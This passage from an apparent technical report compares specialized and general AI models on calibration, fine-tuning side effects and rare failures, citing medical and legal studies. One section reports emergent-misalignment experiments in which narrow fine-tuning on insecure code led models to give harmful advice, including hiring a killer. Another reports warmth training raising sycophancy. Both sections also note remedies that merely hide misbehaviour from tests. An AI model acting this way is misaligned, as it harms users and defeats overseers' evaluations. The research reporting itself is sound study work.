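The larger biomedical model did better in a further test. Testoni and Calixto used conformal prediction to have three of the 70-billion-parameter models produce a set of possible answers for each question, with a target of including the correct answer 90% of the time. OpenBioLLM's sets included it 90.1% of the time and had 1.40 options on average. Llama-3.1-70B's sets were smaller, averaging 1.08 options, but included the correct answer only 85.5% of the time. DeepSeek-R1-70B did better than both, with sets that included the correct answer 93.8% of the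 time and averaged 1.18 options.

OpenBioLLM's overall figure also averages over differences between specialties. Its sets contained the correct answer 92.4% of the time in cardiology but 86.2% in infectious diseases. With 145 questions per specialty, the shortfall in infectious diseases could be due to chance. Still, a specialized medical model covers many tasks, and good calibration across medicine doesn't guarantee good calibration in any one specialty.

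### Instruction training

The stage of training may matter more to calibration than breadth does. In 2023, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 showed that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that later training made its calibration worse. That training included reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. Developers have mostly stopped publishing such results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures.

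Outside researchers can still test open models. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and instruction-trained versions of six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Averaging their results gives:

| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 0.06 |
| Instruction-trained, without chat formatting | 71.8% | 0.19 |
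| Instruction-trained, with chat formatting | 72.9% | 0.22 |

Instruction training made every model more accurate and worse calibrated. The loss of calibration varied a lot between models. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and from 0.06 to 0.42 for Gemma 3 with 4 billion.

Part of the overconfidence arises when an answer is presented as the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the model's confidence was on average 16 to 27 points higher in this case than when the same answer was presented as the user's. For GPT-5.2, the gap was 8 to 22 points. An operator can therefore reduce overconfidence by presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking the model to assess it.

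Researchers disagree about which part of instruction training worsens calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation for calibration applies to training that lowers prediction loss, including ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, but gives no reason to expect calibration after training on rewards or preferences. They compared three versions of Mistral-7B and found that the one fine-tuned on examples stayed fairly well calibrated, while the one also trained on preferences became much worse. *BaseCal* (2026), by contrast, reports that overconfidence arises at both stages. The Mistral comparison can't resolve this disagreement because it covers only three versions of one model.

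Step-by-step reasoning can also worsen calibration, since a model can't easily predict its final answer before it has worked through the problem. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated on math questions when they answered immediately, but not when they reasoned first. When reasoning through school-level problems, the models were underconfident, because their most common answer was nearly always right but individual attempts often differed from it.

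None of this results from generality in the sense of broad training. A base model is trained on the same wide range of text as its instruction-trained version, and the base models in these studies were well calibrated at sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Many specialized models also start from an instruction-trained model and may inherit its overconfidence. A developer who needs only a fixed set of labels can avoid some of the risk by fine-tuning a base model on examples, without preference training. The narrow output makes this possible, even when the base model is as broadly trained as any other.

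### Recalibration on task data

An operator can often correct a model's confidence without retraining it. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides the model's scores z_k for the possible answers by a constant T before turning them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Temperature scaling divides a model's scores by a positive number, T, before converting them to probabilities. A T above 1 lowers the model's confidence in its top answer, and a T below 1 raises it. The top answer stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. In a choice between two options, a score gap of 3.04 gives about 95% confidence when T is 1 and about 82% when T is 2. The operator picks the T that makes the probabilities best fit a set of labeled examples.

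Nandakishore applied temperature scaling to the small specialist model that makes typed decisions about invoices and security alerts. The model was already underconfident, and its developers had shipped it with temperatures between 1.25 and 1.98, which lowered its confidence further. A temperature of 0.47, fitted on 1,000 labeled decisions, reduced ECE on another 1,000 from 0.204 to 0.037.

The labeled examples have to be ones the model hasn't trained on. When Nandakishore retrained the specialist and fitted temperatures on its own training items, ECE rose from 0.024 to 0.087. A more flexible method can also fit the examples too closely. Using a rule set in advance, Nandakishore chose a method that did worse on new data than the single temperature.

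A general model can benefit just as much from recalibration. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, had general models rate texts for qualities such as politeness and state their confidence that each rating was close to the human one. They then fitted a separate correction for each dataset, using 1,000 labeled texts. Platt scaling, which fits a curve with two parameters, often cut calibration error from above 0.4 to below 0.03. Temperature scaling helped much less.

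Wang and colleagues warn that the better-scoring methods gave nearly every rating the same confidence, close to the model's average accuracy. They prefer temperature scaling because it preserves more variation, but their own figures make that preference doubtful. For the stated confidence of one 7-billion-parameter model, Platt scaling lowered the Brier score from 0.376 to 0.157, while temperature scaling lowered it only to 0.250. As with the flat model, the original confidence probably did little to separate good ratings from bad ones, and recalibration can't add that ability.

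When a system's confidence scores are reliable, an operator can set a threshold below which the system abstains or passes the case to a person. Applying a threshold without first checking the scores can make results less accurate. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5-nano rate sentences from the minutes of the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, then estimated the slope relating the committee's stance to inflation. The slope was 0.086 with human ratings and 0.048 with GPT-5-nano's. Keeping only the ratings with confidence above 90 lowered it to 0.026, further from the human result.

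A threshold can also miss its target error rate after recalibration. Nandakishore chose one meant to keep errors among accepted decisions to 10%. Errors exceeded that on new cases, though the threshold did better than passing the same number of decisions to a person at random. Checking such a target takes a lot of data. If the true error rate is 10%, the rate measured in a sample of 100 accepted answers will typically be off by about three percentage points.

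### Narrow models and narrow deployments

Calibration is easier when the task is fixed. In the tax-law example, one temperature can't correct a model that is overconfident about tax and slightly underconfident about everything else, because a change that helps with one makes the other worse. If the model answers only tax questions, one temperature may be enough. The operator can also collect labeled examples that resemble future cases, and can more easily define a correct answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that researchers have yet to agree on how to define confidence or correctness for open-ended writing.

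These advantages come from a narrow deployment scope, so a general model restricted to tax law gets them without any change to its parameters, and a specialized model loses them when it is used on unfamiliar work. A general system could keep a separate correction for each task, as Wang and colleagues did for their datasets, but someone would have to label examples for every task.

Specialized models can be easier to calibrate in practice because their users may have more access to them. A company that runs its own model can read its token probabilities and decide when to update it, while a customer of a commercial chatbot may see only text and may have to recalibrate whenever the provider changes the model. But an open general model offers the same control as an open specialized one.

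A narrow model could still have an advantage in discrimination, which means separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Recalibration can't supply this advantage, so a specialist that had it would remain more useful after both systems had been recalibrated. The biomedical models Testoni and Calixto tested showed no consistent advantage of this kind.

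## What fine-tuning a general model gains and loses

Most specialist language models begin as general models, so researchers can test the effect of narrowing by comparing a specialist with the model it was made from. The two share a design and pre-training, which removes many of the differences that confuse comparisons between finished products. However, like ChessArena's chess model, the specialist was also trained on extra data for its task. To separate the effect of the data from the effect of further training, some studies fine-tune a second copy of the original model in the same way on different data. If only one copy gets worse, the cause is probably its training examples rather than fine-tuning itself.

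### How fine-tuning changes a model

Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter, which takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper and very common method. It leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. A model stores most of its parameters in large tables, or matrices. If W is a matrix with d rows and k columns, the fine-tuned model replaces it with

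W′ = W + (α/r) B A

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α is a constant that sets the strength of the change. The rank, r, is usually small. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million parameters, while an adapter of rank 8 has only 65,536, or 0.4% as many. An operator who keeps the adapter separate can also switch it off and get the starting model back.

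An adapter limits how fine-tuning can change the model, but the change can still affect every answer. A linear probe is more restrictive because the developer freezes the whole model and trains only a simple classifier on the model's internal representation of each input. This can't damage anything the model already does, but it is only useful for tasks with a fixed set of labels.

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at other tasks for the same reason that joint training causes interference. In the earlier example with two parameters, a step for task A alone raises task B's loss by 5η. In joint training, B's gradient would counteract this increase, but a developer who fine-tunes only on A never computes that gradient. When a model loses old abilities this way, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting.

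### Gains on medical questions

In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks and compared several medical models with the models they were built from. They scored each model by a weighted win rate, which measures how it does against the other models rather than its accuracy. On the 19 benchmarks with checkable answers, medical training raised Google's Gemma 3 from 0.321 to 0.378 at 4 billion parameters and from 0.461 to 0.502 at 27 billion. The smaller model's gain was about two-fifths of the gap between the two general models.

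Baichuan-M3 scored slightly lower than its starting model, a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, on checkable answers (0.598 against 0.603) but higher on open-ended ones (0.568 against 0.516).

Medical models were also more likely to ignore instructions about answer format, as were small models in general. Warner and colleagues wrote a grading program that accepts a correct answer in several forms, so this hardly affects the win rates. But it could matter a lot to a hospital whose software expects a single letter and receives a paragraph.

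Medical training helped much less with judging research. *CareMedEval dataset* (Bonzi, Guiggi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 534 questions from French medical exams in which students critique a scientific article. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose exactly the right set of options. The 27-billion-parameter MedGemma answered 28% of questions correctly, compared with 27% for Gemma 3, its starting model. II-Medical-8B scored 13%, compared with 19% for its starting model, Qwen3-8B. This was the only statistically significant difference between a medical model and its starting model. Letting Qwen3-8B reason before answering raised its score to 35%, a far larger gain than medical training gave any model in the study.

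### Adapting general models to medical images

A hospital can also fine-tune a general model on its own data instead of using a ready-made medical one. Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested this choice in *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?*, using 18 models that handle both images and text. They paired general models with medical ones from the same family and compared them on 12 datasets covering X-rays, tissue samples, skin and eyes.

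For diagnosis, they trained a linear probe and measured AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one. For questions about images, they trained LoRA adapters and the part that connects images to the language model, then measured accuracy.

| Comparison | Diagnosis (AUROC) | Questions about images (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither model adapted | Medical ahead by 0.04 (not significant) | Medical ahead by 0.07 |
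| Only the general model adapted | General ahead by 0.18 | General ahead by 0.09 |
| Both adapted, unfamiliar kinds of image | General ahead by 0.05 (not significant) | General ahead by 0.06 |

Adaptation sometimes produced very large gains. On a set of chest X-rays, it raised the general models' average AUROC from 50.4%, about chance level, to 84.5%, close to the best medical model's score.

The middle row describes a realistic choice for a hospital, but it isn't a fair test of medical training because only the general models had trained on examples from the same datasets. The bottom row is fairer, and it suggests that medical training gives little advantage on kinds of image it didn't cover. Adaptation was "light" in that it trained few parameters, but it may still require a lot of data. The chest X-ray set has over 223,000 training images, and Zhong and colleagues did not estimate how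 few would be enough. They also did not measure calibration.

The adapted general models are also specialists, and much narrower ones than the medical models. Their success is further evidence that training data helps most when it closely matches the task.

### Invented medical and legal terms

A model that has learned more about medicine should be better at noticing when a medical term doesn't exist. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, tested this with more than 60,000 invented terms and names, such as "hemophilia lymphoma". They created these by recombining parts of real ones and discarded any that appeared in a collection of over 3 billion documents. They then asked models whether a term exists, what it means, and when or where it originated. A model passes if it abstains, meaning it declines to supply the information. Any other answer counts as a hallucination.

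| Field | General model | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Gemma 3 4B: 90.1% | MedGemma 4B: 47.2% |
| Medicine | Mistral 7B: 66.8% | BioMistral 7B: 76.0% |
| Law | Mistral 7B: 63.8% | SaulLM 7B: 89.7% |

Medical training nearly halved the hallucination rate in one model family and raised it in the other. Legal training raised it by 26 percentage points. The specialist models came from different developers, so these changes could be due to the medical and legal text, the instruction training that came with it, or both. MedGemma, the model that improved, also started from the highest rate and had the most room to improve.

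A model can reach a low rate by abstaining too often. Jung and Gonen found that the general models best at rejecting invented terms also tended to abstain more on real ones. They did not test whether the specialists did the same, so MedGemma may have become more cautious about all terms rather than better at spotting false ones.

The test matters for real use because models respond to rare terms much as they do to invented ones. Across 64 combinations of model, prompt and dataset, abstention on invented terms correlated strongly with abstention on rare real terms (0.78) and only weakly with abstention on common ones (0.31). A specialist model that invents details about a fictional disease may well invent them about a rare real one.

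### Training for a warmer style

Fine-tuning can reduce accuracy even when its examples aren't meant to teach any facts. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them to sound warmer without changing the content. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies.

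The warm models' error rates were on average 7.43 percentage points higher than the originals'. The increase was 8.6 points on medical exam questions and 4.9 points on general trivia. The increase reached 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. Both versions were less accurate when users stated a false belief, but the warm models' accuracy fell more.

Ibrahim and colleagues also fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The loss therefore came from training for warmth, or from something that accompanied warmth in the examples, and not from fine-tuning itself. Asking for warmth in the prompt instead of training for it had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

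A developer could easily have missed the problem. Four of the five warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, and all five refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. The smallest model, Llama with 8 billion parameters, lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

This experiment shows that fine-tuning for one property can damage another that the developer didn't intend to change. It doesn't test the effect of narrowing a model to one task, because warmth is a style and the conversations covered many subjects.

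### Narrow training with broad effects

The most extreme side effects come from experiments on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated ones. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. On a set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. It advised one user with marriage trouble to hire a killer. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a newer model.

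Betley and colleagues also trained one copy of the model on secure code and another on the same insecure code, but with requests that explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. Neither copy became broadly harmful in this way, so narrow training alone can't be the cause. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent behind the training answers matters more than their content.

Later studies produced the effect by fine-tuning models on bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports, at rates of up to 40%. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect, then used 3,202 prompts to measure eight kinds of behavior, including deception, hallucination and discrimination. They excluded prompts from the same field as the fine-tuning data and checked separately whether a model had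 simply become less capable. Models with nearly the same overall rate of harmful answers often misbehaved in quite different ways, so a single score can hide the failure that matters to a particular operator.

For 12 of the datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained models on the same prompts with good answers, and the effect was close to zero. They ran each combination only once, but the result agrees with Betley and colleagues' experiment on secure code. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on accurate reports therefore has little reason to expect this failure. A few bad examples may not cause it either, since Betley and colleagues cite a study in which the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure.

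### Why fine-tuning can do harm

The simplest explanation is overwriting, as in the two-parameter example. A small model probably has less room to avoid this, which would fit the loss of general knowledge in the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Overwriting could also happen when developers broaden a model. Warner and colleagues found that a version of Qwen3 that also handles images did worse on medical text than the text-only version. But forgetting is hard to identify from scores alone. Ministral's reasoning models did worse than its ordinary ones, and Warner and colleagues could not tell whether forgetting, overfitting or poor training data was responsible.

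Another possible cause is training on facts that the starting model hasn't learned. Suppose a developer trains a model on correct answers about a rare disease that was almost absent from its pre-training. The model has little to base those answers on, so it may learn to answer confidently whether or not it has learned the relevant facts. Jung and Gonen cite earlier work that links hallucination to such training, which rewards answering over expressing uncertainty. This could explain the results for BioMistral and SaulLM, and perhaps UltraMedical's overconfidence on medical terms, but none of these comparisons tested it directly.

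Fine-tuning may also remove caution that a model learned during instruction training. A set of radiology reports contains no harmful requests to refuse and probably few unanswerable questions, so training on it does nothing to maintain that caution. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) describes such forgetting as a partial explanation of emergent misalignment. Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues produced the effect in a base model, which had no instruction training to forget. The models they fine-tuned on insecure code also kept refusing most openly harmful requests.

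The broad effects probably also depend on features that many behaviors share. If one internal feature contributes to both insecure code and malicious advice, training that strengthens it for insecure code will also encourage malicious advice. Kaczér and colleagues cite evidence that making a model harmful in general takes a smaller parameter change than making it harmful in only one field, so training tends to produce the general change first. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning shifted a model's internal activity in similar ways on training prompts and unrelated ones. Activity measured before fine-tuning also predicted how harmful the answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Developers might eventually use this to choose which questions to test most carefully.

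### Remedies

Kaczér and colleagues compared several ways of preventing emergent misalignment during fine-tuning. A good method must also let the model learn its new task and keep its answers coherent.

| Remedy | Prevents broad harm | Allows learning of harmless tasks | Keeps answers coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for departing from the starting model | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Adding an "evil" internal signal during training only | Yes | Partly | Yes |
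| Adding an instruction to be evil during training only | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Mixing in random general examples | Partly | Yes | No |
| Mixing in selected general examples | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The penalty adds a term to the loss:

L = L_task + λ D(θ, θ₀)

where θ is the model in training, θ₀ is the starting model, D measures how far their predictions differ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies to every departure, good or bad, so the model learned poorly when the new task required very different behavior, such as an artificial form of arithmetic. The two "evil" methods supply the unwanted trait from outside, so that training has less reason to build it into the parameters. They worked well with example answers, but adding the trait could stop a model from learning at all in reinforcement learning.

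Mixing in selected examples worked best overall. Kaczér and colleagues scored each general example by

s = (L_bad − L_good) / (L_good + ε)

where L_good is the example's loss under a well-behaved model, L_bad is its average loss under several deliberately misaligned ones, and ε is a small constant that stops very low losses from dominating. A high score marks an answer that a misaligned model would be unlikely to give. They also removed refusals from the selected examples, because too many refusals made the fine-tuned model's answers less coherent. This method needs more preparation than random mixing, since someone has to train the misaligned models first.

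These experiments used data designed to do harm, so they can't show how much a remedy would help an ordinary specialist model. Domingues and colleagues also report that the remedies tested so far reduce the effect without removing it. Some only hide it, so the model passes standard tests but still misbehaves when a prompt resembles its training data in some way.

Adapters alone are not enough protection. Researchers have produced emergent misalignment with a single adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, and four of the five warm models were trained with LoRA adapters. The main safety advantage of adapters is that an operator can switch them off for requests outside the specialist's task.

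A developer can also average the parameters of the starting model and the fine-tuned one, θ = (1 − a)θ₀ + aθ₁, choosing a between 0 and 1 to keep most of the new skill and most of the old ones. Pan's poor results from merging reward models are discouraging but don't rule this out, because Pan averaged three specialists with one another rather than with their starting model.

### Accuracy and reliability after fine-tuning

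Fine-tuning often makes a model more accurate at its task, but doesn't by itself make it more reliable. Reliability improved most clearly when the training examples directly rewarded it, as in Dong and colleagues' experiment on following instructions. A developer who wants a fine-tuned model to admit ignorance or keep to a format should therefore include training examples of that behavior, then test both the fine-tuned model and the original for accuracy and for that behavior.

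## Rare failures and inputs outside the expected range

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its starting model on a few hundred test requests can reveal common problems, but will probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten thousand requests. A tail failure is a rare failure, often on an unusual input, that may do more harm than many ordinary errors combined. Generality could make tail failures more or less common. A broad model with limited capacity may lose rare distinctions within a task, but its training data is also more likely to include something similar to an unusual input.

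### Frequency and severity

An operator who cares about tail failures can compare systems by expected harm per request:

H = Σ_i p_i s_i

where p_i is the probability of failure type i and s_i is its severity. Suppose two filing systems each make 200 errors in 10,000 requests, so both are 98% accurate. The first misfiles 200 documents, at a cost of 1 unit each. The second misfiles 199 and deletes one, at a cost of 1,000. The total harm is 200 units for the first system and 1,199 for the second.

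Average accuracy can also hide failures concentrated in one group of cases. *NeuroPlast* reports that when a skin-cancer model trained on images from Vienna was used on images from Barcelona, its accuracy fell from 81.7% to 65.2%, and the share of melanomas it detected fell from 45.2% to 18.6%.

### The rule of three

If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Showing that a rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the same demonstration takes about 47,000 trials.

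Comparing two systems takes even more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates p₁ and p₂ with a standard test, a researcher needs roughly

n ≈ 7.85 (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

trials of each system. If a specialist fails severely once in 10,000 requests and a general model twice, that is about 235,000 trials each.

Few published comparisons are large enough to measure rare failures. The two studies of clinical assistants used 100 hospital queries and 620 physicians' questions, so even if the assistants had made no errors, failure rates of up to 3% and 0.5% respectively would have remained possible. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the radiology company Harrison.ai, describes a much larger test of 13,390 multiple-choice questions about diagnosis. The company's specialist model answered 82.0% correctly, and the general model GPT-5.4 answered 77.6%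 correctly. The test is easily large enough to detect that gap, but if a model made no errors of some severe kind, that would only show that its rate of such errors was below about 1 in 4,500.

The trials also have to be independent. Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, found that all 60 images in a widely used test set for bowel polyps also appear in another test set. A researcher who adds the two sets together counts those 60 images twice and overstates the number of independent trials.

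### Inputs unlike the training data

Many tail failures come from distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. The cause may be a new scanner, a patient with unusual anatomy or a request in unfamiliar wording. A test on data from the training source can't show how well a model will handle such inputs, because training can produce many models that score equally well on that test but rely on different features. For example, one X-ray model may have learned the signs of a disease, while another has learned to recognize the scanner used for the sickest patients. D'Amour and colleagues named this problem underspecification in 2020.

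A specialist model can also fail silently on an input it was not designed for. A classifier with two labels, "normal" and "pneumonia", has to give one of them to every image, including a picture of a knee. Its confidence score may still be high, because the score only compares the available labels. *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection* describes this danger in tumor classifiers, which can confidently assign a label to tumor types absent from their training data.

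A general model's training data may well include images of knees, and the model can reply that the image doesn't show a chest. But broad training doesn't guarantee such a reply. The general models that Jung and Gonen tested supplied details about most of the invented medical terms they were given.

### A break-even example

Suppose a specialist errs on 1% of inputs within its scope and 40% of those outside it, while a general model errs on 2% and 5%. These figures are invented for illustration. If q is the share of inputs outside the specialist's scope, the overall error rates are:

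- specialist: 0.01(1 − q) + 0.40q
- general model: 0.02(1 − q) + 0.05q

The two error rates are equal when q = 0.01/0.36, or about 2.8%. Above that share, the general model makes fewer errors. A buyer who tests only in-scope inputs would find that the specialist makes half as many errors, but could still choose the worse system. If each out-of-scope error does ten times as much harm as an in-scope one, the general model does less harm once q exceeds about 0.3%.

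Now suppose a detector recognizes 90% of out-of-scope inputs and passes them to a person. The specialist errs on 40% of the remaining 10%, which is 4% of all out-of-scope inputs, compared with 5% for the general model. The specialist therefore has the lower error rate at every value of q, but more inputs are referred to a person.

| Out-of-scope share | Specialist's error rate | General model's error rate | Specialist's error rate with detector | Inputs referred to a person |
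|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 4.9% | 2.3% | 1.3% | 9% |
| 30% | 12.7% | 2.9% | 1.9% | 27% |

This comparison favors the specialist because only it has a detector. If the general model had the same detector, it would lead again once q exceeded about 22%. The example also assumes that the person never makes a mistake and that the detector never flags an in-scope input.

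### Detectors in practice

Real detectors do flag inputs that the model can handle. *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* (Bennett, Woodland and colleagues, 2026) tested six detectors on a specialist model that outlines the liver in scans and was already in use at a US cancer center. Three readers judged the model's outlines for 500 patients and found that 18 needed major edits.

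The best detector compared outlines from five versions of the model and flagged scans on which the versions disagreed. It caught all 18 failures, while a detector based on the model's confidence caught nine. It also flagged 12% of the good outlines from the center and 23% of those from other sites. In total, it flagged nearly four good outlines for every failure. In the break-even example with 1% of inputs out of scope, a 12% false-alarm rate would raise referrals from 0.9% to about 12.8% of all inputs.

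The detector missed none of the 18 failures, but 18 is too few to show that it is close to perfect. The 95% upper bound on its miss rate is still about 15%. Bennett and colleagues also point out that an operator may have to find new failures and reset the threshold whenever the model changes, which is hard when failures are rare.

A developer can instead train a model to recognize when it should hand over a task. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, gave a language model a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and an amount c in between for a safe fallback, such as answering "I don't know". A model that maximizes its expected reward should attempt a task only if its chance of success is above c. In practice, standard training methods sometimes produced a model that always fell back. Arora and colleagues avoided this by maximizing

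(1 − c) log p_S + c log(1 − p_E)

where p_S is the probability of success and p_E the probability of an error. The first term falls without limit as success becomes very unlikely, so training keeps pushing the model away from constant fallback.

On AIME, a set of competition math problems, the most cautious setting cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. However, these figures imply that the model handed over more than 70% of the problems. The AIME problems were difficult but within scope, and a model that can judge difficulty may still fail to notice an unfamiliar kind of input.

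### Image models at new hospitals

The break-even example assumes that a general model loses less than a specialist on unfamiliar inputs. Kutlusan and Li tested something close to this assumption. They adapted DINOv2, a general image model pre-trained on 142 million ordinary images, to outline polyps, breast tumors or skin lesions. They compared it with two specialist designs, plain and residual U-Nets, trained from scratch on the same medical images. The score was the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between the predicted region A and the correct region B:

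Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap.

| Measure | Plain U-Net | Residual U-Net | Adapted general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice, polyps, training sources | 0.880 | 0.872 | 0.878 |
| Dice, polyps, two outside sources | 0.685 | 0.671 | 0.734 |
| Dice, breast tumors, training source | 0.818 | 0.824 | 0.803 |
| Dice, breast tumors, two outside sources | 0.643 | 0.622 | 0.709 |
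| Dice below 0.1, 636 outside polyp images | 54 | 69 | 48 |
| Dice below 0.1, 512 outside breast images | 57 | 60 | 31 |
| No lesion found, 636 outside polyp images | 0 | 3 | 12 |

The adapted model performed best on all eight outside test sets, although two of its leads over the plain U-Net were small enough to be run-to-run variation. On breast images, it also had about half as many near-total failures. The difference for polyps could easily be due to chance.

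But the adapted model completely missed more polyps, most of them small. These misses could be more dangerous than partial outlines, which may at least draw a doctor's attention to the right place. Kutlusan and Li suggest that the cause is resolution, because the model divides each image into a 16-by-16 grid and a small polyp covers only two or three cells. If so, the problem comes from the model's design, and a specialist model with the same grid would also have it.

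Because the adapted model outlines only one kind of lesion, its results support pre-training on broad data more than using one model for many tasks. The comparison is also uneven, because DINOv2 has about three times as many parameters as the U-Nets and was trained on far more images.

Adaptation could in principle destroy the advantage of broad pre-training. Full fine-tuning can change a model's internal features to suit the new training data and make them less useful elsewhere, an effect called feature distortion that Kumar and colleagues described in 2022. Kutlusan and Li found little sign of this in polyp images, where full fine-tuning and training small adapters gave Dice scores within about 0.013 of each other on the outside datasets.

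*nnFoundation* (2026) reports a smaller benefit for three-dimensional scans from pre-training on outside partners' datasets. Pre-trained models scored 0.042 higher in Dice than models trained from scratch when both used 10% of the available fine-tuning data, and 0.019 higher when both used 20%. Broad pre-training may therefore help most when task examples are scarce.

### The content of pre-training

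Breadth helps less when the broad data has little to do with the task. *CRS-Bench* (2026) tested image models on a shift between two collections of chest X-rays from different institutions. Models with medical pre-training averaged an AUROC of 0.717, while generalist models averaged 0.540, barely better than chance. But one medical model scored only 0.504, so medical pre-training didn't guarantee a good score.

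*Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift* (2026) found a similar pattern among 15 pre-trained models. The two best were built for mammograms, but a general image model was competitive, and further pre-training on a single mammogram collection didn't improve results on outside data. In pathology, *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (2026) concludes that robustness depends more on a model's design and the diversity of its pre-training data than on its size. Diverse pre-training data from within a field may therefore matter more for robustness than added diversity from other fields.

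Pre-training can also teach a model the wrong features. According to the review *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025), many pathology models encode the medical center an image came from more strongly than the biology it shows.

### Evidence that favors specialists

In *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records*, Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues (2025) took a model broadly pre-trained on Stanford patient records and applied it to records from Columbia University's medical center. For each prediction task, they trained a simple classifier on top of the model with Columbia data. This combination consistently did worse than specialist models trained only on Columbia data. The two hospitals record care very differently, averaging 28.6 distinct events per patient per year at Stanford and 118.4 at Columbia.

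The specialists had an advantage because they were trained and tested at the same hospital. The result shows that local data can be more useful than broad pre-training, but not that a specialist from Stanford would have done better at Columbia. It also covers only one transferred model and one destination. In a separate test with models pre-trained locally, Jeanselme and colleagues found that pre-training brought limited gains for two conditions affecting fewer than 1% of patients. They suggest that pre-training may not capture such rare conditions, which fits the theory that limited capacity affects rare distinctions first.

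Some specialized models still perform well at new sites. The liver model that Bennett and colleagues tested received an average rating of 4.47 out of 5 on scans from the cancer center and 4.49 on scans from 69 sites in seven countries. Its failures mostly involved unusual anatomy, such as an enlarged left lobe or many cysts. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) likewise reports that prediction errors at five hospitals rose as patients became less similar to those in the development data. The share of unusual patients may therefore be a better guide to a model's reliability than whether the hospital is new.

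The small specialist model that sorts patients' requests also kept its lead on another platform. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* scored models by F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1. The specialist fell from 0.680 on its home platform to about 0.58 on the other, while the general model Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.585 to 0.389. Qwen had no training on either platform's requests, so its fall suggests that the second set was harder.

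### A test on the specialists' worst cases

In *Can General-Purpose Omnimodels Compete with Specialists?*, Zhang, Chen and Zhou (2025) ran a specialist model on each of three medical image tasks and selected the 5% of images on which it did best and the 5% on which it did worst. They then tested Google's general model Gemini on the same images without further training. On the specialists' worst images, Gemini's Dice score was 0.24 for polyps and 0.21 for breast tumors, compared with 0.04 and 0.03 for the specialists. For retinal blood vessels, the specialist scored higher even on its worst images, with 0.59 to Gemini's 0.28.

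The selection strongly favors Gemini because the images were chosen for another model's failures on them. Any model whose failures are partly different will usually score better on such images, and choosing Gemini's worst images could have reversed the result. A fairer test would have a third party choose the difficult images. Scores of 0.21 and 0.24 are still failures by any clinical standard. The polyp and breast results do show that the systems failed on somewhat different images.

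### Changed tasks and interfaces

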